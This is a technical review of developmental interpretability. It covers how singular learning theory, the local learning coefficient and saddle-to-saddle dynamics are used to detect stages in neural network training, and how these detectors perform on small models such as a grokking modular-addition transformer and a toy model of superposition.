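# Detecting developmental stages in training to decide where interpretability effort should go

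## What a developmental stage is and why detecting one might save work

Developmental interpretability is the study of how the mechanisms inside a neural network form during training. It is an offshoot of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computation inside a network produces a given behaviour. Most mechanistic interpretability researchers start from the finished network. Developmental interpretability researchers also study copies saved during training, hoping that a mechanism is easier to find if they can watch it form.

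It is hard to find which parts of a language model matter for a particular behavior. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. A transformer with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer has 5,120 heads, and the parameter file doesn't label which ones matter for closing a bracket or recalling a date.

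The standard test is ablation, in which the researcher removes a head's output, or replaces it with an average, and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. Running 5,120 such tests for one behaviour is feasible. But components usually work in circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a mechanism through their connections. A behaviour may persist when either of two heads is removed and fail only when both are. The same transformer has about 13 million pairs of heads, and far more sets of three or four, so the researcher needs some reason to test certain components before others.

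Training might supply one. The training algorithm, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), feeds a batch of text through the network and computes the loss, which is high when the network gave the actual next tokens a low probability. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this step many thousands of times. The loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps. Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the parameters.

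A developmental stage is a period of training between two boundaries set by a stated measurement. One researcher might place boundaries at the ends of flat stretches in the loss curve, while another might place them when the model gets better at using long contexts. These measurements can divide the same run differently, so a count of stages means little unless the measurement is named.

### The proposal

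Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, argued for organising interpretability around abrupt changes during training, which they called phase transitions. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network forms in these transitions, though not necessarily all of it, for a researcher to find them, interpret what changed in each, and combine the results into an account of the final network. They expected the transitions to help researchers decide "when and where to look" with other interpretability tools. One of their two main examples was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Induction heads form in a short window of training.

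Hoogland and his co-authors credit the idea of studying intermediate checkpoints to Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* and a 2022 paper by Teehan and colleagues. They added an emphasis on transitions and a mathematical theory of them, singular learning theory (SLT). SLT is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. It also provided candidate detectors, chiefly the learning coefficient, which measures how complex a solution is.

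*Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed starting with networks whose final structure was already known. Researchers would track several metrics through training, save checkpoints at the transitions, sort the weights at each transition by whether they took part in it, interpret the network at those checkpoints, and compare the results with the structures in the final network. If the structures found at the transitions do not together make up the known mechanism, the method has missed something.

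The proposal also lists ways it could fail, and these are still a good guide to what the evidence has to settle. Perhaps only a few large structures form abruptly and almost everything else develops gradually. Perhaps transitions happen all the time somewhere in the weights, and nobody can tell which ones matter. A transition might involve most of the model, so researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network each time. Or the structures might form in clean transitions but be so isolated from one another that researchers can't work out how the model functions as a whole.

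Hoogland and colleagues responded to the worry about size by citing findings that learning can succeed, or mostly does take place, within a small number of directions in parameter space. These findings give less support than they seem to, because moving along a single direction can change every weight in the network a little, so learning along a few directions could still spread change over all the heads. They also cited pruning, the deletion of weights that a network can do without. Pruning is more relevant, but it still concerns individual weights rather than whole components.

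### Narrowing in time, in place and in kind

Detecting a developmental stage could narrow a search by indicating when in training to look, where in the model to look, or what kind of thing to look for. It helps to distinguish these because a detector can succeed at one and fail at another.

Narrowing in time means knowing which checkpoints to compare. Suppose a run has 200 checkpoints and a detector puts a boundary between numbers 40 and 45. Someone studying the run's history can then compare two or three checkpoints instead of all 200. Someone who only wants to study the final network had just one checkpoint to examine anyway, so the boundary helps them only if the comparison leads to something else they can use.

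Knowing when a stage occurred is usually useful because it helps show which components changed. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the components that changed within a detected window as candidates for the mechanism. If only 30 of the 5,120 heads changed a great deal in the window, the number of pairs to test falls from 13 million to 435. This saving depends on the change being concentrated in a few heads. A sharp change in overall performance can also be the sum of gradual changes in many heads, and Barez and colleagues warn that dating the transition then doesn't help identify the components.

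Narrowing in kind means learning which data or behaviour the change concerns. If the loss fell mainly on text with repeated phrases, the researcher knows which prompts to use in the ablations and has a first guess at what the new mechanism does. Breaking the loss down by kind of data can also reveal a change hidden in the overall curve. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of the proposal, pointed out that the loss is an average over something like thousands of subtasks, so a circuit that serves one of them may appear suddenly and barely change the average.

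### Whether to start from the finished network

Researchers disagree about whether to begin with training. Neel Nanda, who had worked on induction heads at Anthropic, told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview for the AXRP podcast that mechanistic interpretability is, to a first approximation, entirely about the final network. He sees the core task as understanding a single checkpoint, even if that takes a great deal of time and effort. He gave the example of his work on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. He worked hard to understand the network at the end of training, and then the explanation of what happened during training "just fell out".

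Nanda did suggest that some parts of a network might be like vestigial organs, useful early in training and still present at the end even though a later algorithm has superseded them. An analyst with only the final checkpoint would struggle to explain them. He knew of no concrete example, but said he would be very surprised if this never happened. Saphra goes further, arguing that we can fully understand a model's internals only if we know how they developed, because analyzing only the final checkpoint may lead us to misidentify a structure's function or origin.

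The disagreement is about what a researcher has to know before the detector works. A progress measure, a quantity that rises steadily while a mechanism forms, normally comes from analyzing the completed mechanism. Researchers then apply it to earlier checkpoints, as Barez and colleagues describe. This is an interesting way to learn when a known mechanism formed, but it saves no work in finding the mechanism, so Nanda's order of operations stands. A detector saves work only if it can flag a change, and preferably its location, before anyone knows what the mechanism is. General-purpose measures such as the learning coefficient attract interest for this reason, even where a purpose-built score for a known kind of head takes less compute and is clearer.

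### The safety argument

Safety is another reason to detect transitions, independent of saving interpretability work. In a comment on the 2023 post, the user johnswentworth argued that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case, because transitions are the most important moments to detect for safety. A network changes slowly between transitions, so an observer has plenty of warning and can extrapolate where its behaviour is heading, but extrapolation fails when the change is sudden. The survey makes the same point about testing: if a capability can appear after a little more training, behavioural tests of an intermediate checkpoint give limited assurance about the final model.

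This argument seems right, but it requires an earlier signal than the search for mechanisms does. An interpretability researcher can study saved checkpoints after the run is over. Someone who wants to halt a run, which the proposal mentions as an ideal use, needs the signal during the transition at the latest. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether one could look at a network and see an algorithm before the network acquired it. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind transitions, and that in limited experience with toy models the learning coefficient had changed earlier. He did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure when it starts to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, so a researcher would not need to trace back through its formation. If so, a few checkpoints around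 each boundary would be enough. Three years later, Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the early-warning evidence was still retrospective, and that nobody had yet used the learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

### What "phase transition" means

Much of the argument about the proposal has been an argument about this term, which covers at least three different things.

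Most of the deep learning literature uses "developmental stage" to describe a curve in which some measure of performance stays flat, changes quickly and flattens again. This pattern is easy to observe, and calling it a stage implies very little else. The shape can come from the choice of measure, since exact-match accuracy may jump while the probability that the model gives to the right answer climbs smoothly.

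In SLT it describes a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the data. As the number of data samples passes some critical value, the posterior can shift abruptly from one region of parameter space to another. The variable here is the amount of data, not the number of training steps, and no single network moves along a path.

In the physicist's sense, a phase transition occurs when the state that minimises a system's free energy changes abruptly in character as some condition, such as temperature, varies smoothly. Calling a change a phase transition in this sense is a claim about its cause as well as its shape.

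When Timaeus, a research organisation set up to pursue this agenda, announced itself in October 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur when training networks larger than toy models. The commenter knew of many S-shaped loss curves in realistic cases but none that clearly met the physicist's definition of a phase transition, and admitted to not being very familiar with the notion the post was using. The commenter thought induction-like heads probably produce an S-shape for a more ordinary reason. The behaviour needs two components, each useless without the other, so neither improves much until both have begun to work.

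A toy model with only two parameters can produce a plateau followed by a steep rise. Let the parameters a and b stand for the strengths of two components, and let the loss be ½(1 − ab)², so that the model does well only when the product ab is near 1. Under gradient descent in small steps, a grows at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). If they start equal, their product p obeys dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), which gives the S-shaped logistic curve. The product takes 1.2 units of time to reach 0.1 if it starts at 0.01, and 3.5 if it starts at 0.0001. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 2.2 units in both cases. A smaller starting value therefore lengthens the plateau without changing the steepness of the rise. The energy landscape doesn't change during this process, and the minimum of the loss stays at ab = 1.

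Murfet replied by distinguishing two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, the path of training is strongly influenced for a time by one critical point of the loss (a point where its slope is zero), and then by another. The toy model above fits this description, since its path lingers near a = b = 0 and then moves to ab = 1. A Bayesian transition is the shift of the posterior. Murfet said this kind does count as a first-order phase transition in statistical physics if the posterior is treated as a Boltzmann distribution, which assigns probabilities to states based on their energies.

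He granted that the link between dynamical and Bayesian transitions is not obvious. SLT offers one, because critical points of the loss also dominate the phases of the posterior, so a given dynamical transition may have a Bayesian transition behind it. With enough data, the main condition is that the later point has the higher learning coefficient. If the later point were both more accurate and simpler, the posterior would have favoured it from the start and would not shift. Researchers can check this by estimating the coefficient at both points. Murfet said his group had done so for one toy model. He added that Bayesian transitions in larger networks were not yet established, but that he was reasonably confident they exist. The commenter accepted the distinction, agreed that the two-component toy cases are clearly dynamical transitions, and asked people to say which notion they mean when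 they cite each other's work.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged a gap between the phase transitions of singular learning theory (SLT) and what happens in a single training run. They wrote that a single run resembles an individual particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They conjectured that most of the transitions people report in training are genuine phase transitions in SLT's sense. Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed the post, wrote that the theory was missing two key pieces, one of which was the relation between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable. She also doubted that transitions should be central, since SLT might explain how networks generalise whether or not they learn in jumps.

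The strict definition matters less for finding a mechanism than for choosing a detector. A change that is merely S-shaped can still usefully mark the window in which two heads began to work together. But the theoretical reason to expect the learning coefficient to change at such moments comes from the Bayesian sense of the term.

Defining a developmental stage does not settle how often structure forms abruptly. Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew of was that transitions exist, but it was unclear how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. Murfet expected transitions to fall along a spectrum of size, with the large ones easy to find and the small ones hard to see at all, so that researchers would not be overwhelmed by them. He thought the approach might fail if there were a gap in that spectrum between a few conspicuous transitions that need no new theory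 and the ones that matter for safety, which would be too small to study without a great deal of computation. By February 2024, after four months of research, Timaeus reported that, in its own judgement, its work had significantly reduced its uncertainty about how common transitions are and whether it could detect them.

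## Why theory expects stage boundaries to mark new structure

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's parameters near a given solution. A lower λ means there are more ways to change the parameters without harming the loss. SLT predicts that λ rises when the posterior shifts from one solution to another. For Bayesian learning, a theorem supports this prediction under stated conditions. For networks trained by gradient descent, it is still a conjecture, supported by small experiments and partial arguments.

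### Volume near a solution

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined λ through a volume. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss, which is the average loss over all the data the network could meet, and draw a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero,

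V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, which is about a thousand for λ = 10 and about 33,000 for λ = 15. So λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time the tolerance halves.

If the loss rises quadratically in each of d independent directions, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose widths shrink like √ε. Its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, or 1/2 per direction. Making the loss steeper changes c but not λ. If the loss rises as the fourth power of a parameter, the width in that direction shrinks only like ε^(1/4), so the direction contributes 1/4 to λ. A parameter that the network doesn't use contributes 0, because the width in its direction doesn't depend on ε.

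Parameters can also be jointly redundant. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum of the two parameters matters, so the low-loss region is a strip along the line u = −v with a width proportional to √ε. This gives λ = 1/2, whereas two independent quadratic parameters would give λ = 1.

Attention heads contain a lot of this redundancy. A head computes where to attend from its query and key matrices, and only their product affects the result. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) derives λ for such a pair in a graph attention model. If each matrix has d rows and k columns and the product has full rank k, then λ = (2dk − k²)/2, provided that the data reveal every change in the product. For d = 512 and k = 64, the pair has 65,536 parameters, and λ is 30,720 rather than 32,768, which is half the parameter count. λ is lower because 4,096 directions in parameter space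 change both matrices without changing their product.

The logarithm in the volume law matters when flat regions cross. If the loss is u²v², the region where the loss is at most ε is a cross along both axes. Its area within the square where u and v each range from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

### The switch between two solutions

After n samples, the posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL_n(w))φ(w) over that region. Here L_n is the average loss on the samples, and φ is the prior, the distribution assumed before any data arrive. The region's free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

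The volume law gives the free energy by a short, informal argument. If a setting's loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, its factor exp(−nL_n) is negligible next to the best one. The settings that count therefore fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Multiplying by exp(−nL_n(w*)) and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

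F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows only like log n. A simple solution can therefore hold most of the probability when there is little data, even though it fits worse. The probability shifts to the more accurate solution once there is enough data.

Suppose solution A has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B has loss 0.49 and λ = 15. Ignoring the smaller terms, B has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, at about n = 4,170 samples. The odds shift quickly, from about 330 to 1 in favour of A at 3,500 samples to about 1,650 to 1 in favour of B at 5,000, even though both losses stay fixed. The smaller terms can change when the switch happens. For example, adding a constant of 5 to B's free energy, perhaps because the prior gives B less weight, delays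 it to about 4,730 samples.

A network's loss may have many such solutions, and the posterior can pass through a series of them, each with a lower loss and a higher λ. If different solutions correspond to different internal structures, a jump in λ marks new structure. On this analogy, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places its stage boundaries at plateaus in the estimated λ curve, treating each plateau as a brief pause at one solution before the move to the next.

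### Estimating λ at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters are disturbed in a particular way:

λ̂(w*) = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

In this formula, w* is the checkpoint and n is the number of examples. E is an average over parameters w drawn near the checkpoint, with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the draw favours low losses, and the recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n. A larger localization γ keeps the samples closer to w*.

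The factor nβ comes from the volume law. If the spring is weak, the average excess loss under this distribution is about λ/(nβ), with each quadratic direction contributing 1/(2nβ) and each quartic direction 1/(4nβ). Multiplying by nβ therefore recovers λ.

Researchers draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent:

1. Start at the checkpoint w* and record its loss.
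2. Take a small batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss at the current parameters w.
3. Move w by η/2 times the sum of two pushes, where η is the step size. One push is −nβ times the gradient, and the other is γ(w* − w).
4. Add random Gaussian noise with variance η to every parameter, and record the loss.
5. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, and discard the early ones, before the loss has levelled off.
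6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ. Averaging over several independent chains reduces the noise.

The estimate of λ depends on the sampler's settings. If the step is too small or the chain too short, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate comes out low. If the step is too large, the sampler diverges. The spring also makes the estimate depend on how steep the loss is, which the exact λ does not. In a direction where the loss is ½hw², the estimator returns ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of exactly ½. Hoogland and colleagues report γ = 100 and an nβ of about 22 for their two-layer language model. At those values, a direction with h = 4.6 contributes only about 1/4, the same as a quartic direction in the exact theory.

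Lau and colleagues tested the estimator's accuracy on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact learning coefficient. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinearity between them. The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters, whether Lau and colleagues constructed the solution by hand or found it by training. This is good evidence that the sampling works near a minimum, but much weaker evidence that it works in nonlinear networks, for which exact values are rarely available. The estimator has further difficulties in large language models. For an image classifier, Lau and colleagues recommended comparing estimates between similar models instead of interpreting the absolute values.

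Estimating λ for small models takes a manageable but not trivial amount of compute. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 hours on one A100 GPU to estimate it across the checkpoints of a language model with around 3 million parameters. Additional runs with fewer chains took about 2 TPU hours each.

### Where training departs from the theorem

The free energy formula measures time by the amount of data, n, rather than the number of training steps. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that practitioners typically run SGD on a fixed data sample, so n need not change during training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) also notes that the parameters SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior.

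Adding a little noise to gradient descent doesn't make it fully equivalent to sampling from the posterior. Langevin dynamics does sample the posterior, given constant noise and unlimited time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) shows why the order of the limits matters. If the noise goes to zero first, training becomes plain gradient descent and can stay stuck wherever it first settles, but if time goes to infinity first, the noise eventually carries the parameters over every barrier. Real training has limited time and limited noise, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the region where the posterior is concentrated.

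Watanabe's theory also assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning roughly that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with ReLU activations can violate this because ReLU has a kink at zero. Lau and colleagues rely on a further condition about the variance of the loss differences, and say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data.

A more practical problem is that the estimator requires a local minimum. In the two-component toy model described earlier, with loss ½(1 − ab)², training slows near a = b = 0, but that point is a saddle because raising a and b together lowers the loss. The volume definition gives no λ there, even though this plateau is what a stage detector should describe.

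If a checkpoint is taken while the loss is falling steeply, the loss has a slope g at w* and the sampler drifts downhill. To a first approximation, this changes the estimate by −(nβg)²/γ, so a large enough slope makes the estimate negative. A stronger spring (larger γ) reduces this error, but it also reduces how much weakly curved directions contribute to the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not local minima. They obtained stable estimates throughout training by localizing strongly, but they describe why this works as an open problem. One of their guesses is that the estimator measures the LLC of some other function that does have a critical point at the current parameters. Their stability result is useful, but strong localization would produce some stability anyway. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*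 (2025) proposes a related volume measure based on how much the network's outputs change, partly so that it would apply far from a minimum without the localizing term.

### The evidence for a bridge

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison, using a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six features into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and at the main solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating the whole figure doesn't change its output, so a hexagon has λ = 17/2 = 8.5. A pentagon also leaves the sixth arrow and its bias free to vary, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 14/2 = 7. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon,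 0.048 compared with 0.069.

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior should shift from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of sample sizes and saw the shift between 600 and 700. So the Bayesian half of the argument holds in this network, even though the formula is only guaranteed as the sample size grows without limit.

They then trained the same network by SGD, starting some runs near a four-cornered solution so that training would pass through several high-loss solutions. The loss plateaued at the levels of solutions they had already classified, and the estimated λ rose when the loss dropped. Without extra tuning, the estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, but they were still in the right order.

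But SGD never made the jump from pentagon to hexagon. Chen and colleagues say that transitions in the posterior and jumps in training need not be related, since solutions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. They conjecture the narrower link that Murfet described, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: each jump in training has an underlying posterior transition. Their calculations supported this for all the jumps they observed except two, where the analysis was inconclusive. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't predict which posterior transitions will appear in training, or when.

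In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) make a more general argument about SGD. They model its long-run behaviour as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They argue that, for reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into something like a tempered posterior (one with β in the exponent), adjusted for which parameters it can reach. They report supporting experiments on several models and datasets. This is encouraging for late training, when the parameters have had time to settle, but they often haven't settled at a stage boundary.

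*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the free energy account verified for Bayesian learning in small models and "conjecturally related" to stagewise learning under SGD. The account also suggests that λ should tend to rise, but Hoogland and colleagues found stages in which the estimate falls. The theory makes λ a sensible detector to test, but it doesn't justify inferring new structure from the λ curve alone.

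### Stages without a posterior

Theory also gives a reason to expect stages that doesn't depend on a Bayesian argument. A saddle is a point where the loss is flat to first order but still falls in some direction. With very small initial weights, training can pass near a series of saddles, pausing at each one before it escapes. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that gradient descent visits saddles of increasing rank, where rank is the number of independent patterns in the linear map the network has learned. They proved a theorem about the passage between the first two saddles and supported the rest with numerical experiments.

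The toy model from earlier illustrates the mechanism when it has three independent patterns to learn, with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each pattern needs a pair of weights a and b whose product must reach its strength s. If the two weights start equal, their product p obeys dp/dt = 2p(s − p). When p starts at 0.0001, the three patterns reach half strength at times 4.6, 8.5 and 15.6. Their rises from 10 to 90 per cent don't overlap, so the loss falls in three separate steps. When p starts at 0.01, the half-strength times are 2.3, 3.9 and 6.4, and the rises overlap so much that the steps blur together. The same network learning the same patterns can therefore show three stages or hardly any, depending on its initial weights.

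In this account, each new stage adds structure in the form of another pattern in the learned map. The account also measures time correctly, in training steps, because it models gradient descent step by step. The sequence of stages seems to hold with random batches too. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that SGD noise doesn't fundamentally alter the sequence, and that the noise along a pattern's direction peaks before the network has completely learned that pattern, so the noise carries some information about progress.

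This result may not extend to language models, which are not linear. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists deep linear networks among the field's solvable models, comparable to the harmonic oscillator in physics. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on showing that they behaved like linear ones, and it studies the first escape in ReLU networks directly. The result also depends on very small initial weights, which are a special condition, although *The Accuracy Well* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that depth makes this condition less strict.

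Researchers have usually had to invent a measure of complexity for each setting, such as rank for linear networks. Lau and colleagues suggest that λ could serve as a common measure. That would be useful, but the pauses happen near saddles, where λ is undefined, so applying it there would require more theory than currently exists.

### Why not use the Hessian?

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues measure curvature. It is a more familiar way to study the shape of the loss than λ, but it misses part of what λ measures. In the table, half the rank of the Hessian is the total from counting 1/2 for every direction with curvature at the minimum.

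| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Half the Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² + z² | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| x² + y², with z unused | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ + z⁴ | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The Hessian rank doesn't distinguish a quartic direction from an unused one, because the second derivative is zero in both. In the last two rows, the whole Hessian is zero although λ differs. The trace and the largest eigenvalue depend mainly on the steepest directions, so they give little information about the flat ones.

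The difference between λ and Hessian measures can matter in real networks. Varadarajan and colleagues found that when the correct query–key product has less than full rank, second-order analysis identifies the ordinary curved directions but can't determine λ for the rest. Older free energy calculations used the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined when an eigenvalue is zero. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights without changing its function can also change Hessian measures, but λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

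Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimated λ with the Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue on a small transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its context. The Hessian measures missed three of the four boundaries found with λ. This shows that the measures respond to different things, but not which is better, because λ was used to define the boundaries. Deciding that requires independent evidence about the network's behaviour and components.

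### What λ does not identify

A change in λ doesn't identify which computation changed. In the polygon network, a rise of 1.5 meant that three parameters had become fixed, but Chen and colleagues knew this because they had already worked out the solutions. In an unfamiliar network, the same rise could come from six new quartic directions, or from one mechanism forming while another disappears.

A higher λ also doesn't mean a more sophisticated algorithm. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one parameter, w, that computes w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The model computes the identity at w = 1, where λ is 1/2, and the lookup table at w = 0, where λ is only 1/16. The identity is a far simpler function, but in this model it requires a more precise setting of w.

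Even a perfect estimate of λ for the whole network can't show which attention head in a layer changed, because exchanging all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves both the network's function and λ unchanged. λ therefore has the same value whether a new mechanism forms in head 3 or head 7. To find out which head to study, a researcher has to measure the components separately.

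## Small models whose mechanism is already known

The most direct way to test a stage detector is to run it on a small model that researchers already understand and check whether the detector responds when the known mechanism forms. It is harder to establish whether the detector would have helped someone who didn't yet know the mechanism. Researchers also understand some of these models better than others. They worked out the computation of the modular addition network below from its weights, but in the regression and gridworld experiments they know only what the model does, not how its weights do it.

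### Grokking on modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 50 + 80 gives 17). The model had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

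The finished network computes addition as rotation. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The output weights then score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.

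This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If the scores from all five frequencies are added with equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

The evidence for this account is strong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%.

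These ablations gave two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and it falls as the Fourier solution becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, and rises as the network starts to depend on the Fourier solution.

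| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit forms while the test loss is flat. The loss drops suddenly later, when weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters, removes the memorised solution. The test loss therefore detects the circuit late. A researcher who compared checkpoints on either side of the drop would mostly see memorisation disappearing, and would have to go back thousands of epochs to watch the circuit form.

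The restricted and excluded losses identify the right period of training, but they couldn't have been used to discover the mechanism, because both require the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the finished network. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, so even in the best example, researchers analysed the finished network before measuring how its mechanism developed.

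Two other measures from the same experiment required less prior knowledge. The Gini coefficient, which measured how unevenly the weights were distributed over Fourier frequencies, rose sharply during cleanup. Computing it requires guessing that these frequencies matter, but not which ones. The sum of squared weights requires no guess, and its curve bent at each phase boundary. Someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have used that curve to date the phases roughly, with very little computation, but they couldn't have learned from it to look for sines and cosines.

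Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, took a lot of manual work to derive, and couldn't predict when the transition would happen.

### The local learning coefficient during grokking

The LLC can be estimated without knowing the algorithm. It should fall during grokking, as the model moves from the memorising solution to the general one. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so the accuracy term in the free energy is about the same for each, and the posterior favours the one with the lower λ.

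Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured λ while training a network on modular addition with p = 53. The network was a two-layer model, not a transformer, with about 163,000 parameters and 1,024 hidden neurons that each square their input. Averaged over 100 random seeds, λ rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. They estimated λ from the training data alone, so it gave information about generalisation without held-out examples.

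This is a success for the LLC, although the trace of the Hessian, a more familiar measure, did about as well at the transition. It also peaked before the network generalised and then fell. The two curves separated only after accuracy had levelled off, when λ kept falling and the trace started to rise. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as further simplification of the internal representation, combined with steeper loss in the directions that still matter. This is plausible, but they compared λ with loss, accuracy and curvature, not with a direct measure of the Fourier circuit, so the result doesn't show whether λ peaks during circuit formation or at the start of cleanup.

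Their exact formulas don't establish the fall either, and the measured curve is better evidence for it. For this network, the formula for the memorising solution puts λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the formula for a generic solution after feature learning gives about 80,900. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output layer. Cullen and colleagues also point out that the second figure would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct neurons.

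Predicting the timing of grokking is harder still. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy, by analogy with the rate of a chemical reaction. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, only 168 grokked. Lakkapragada judged the relationship among those 168 consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was poor. Even a good fit would be hard to use as a warning, because the calculation needs the LLC after grokking as well as before.

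### Jumps between polygons

The polygon network from the discussion of Bayesian transitions compresses six features into two dimensions and allows a stricter comparison. Chen and colleagues listed 18 families of critical points, each with a characteristic loss, so they could identify a plateau in training by its loss.

Both the loss and the LLC change when the known structure changes. This happened in the runs that started near a four-cornered solution and in 400 others that started from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

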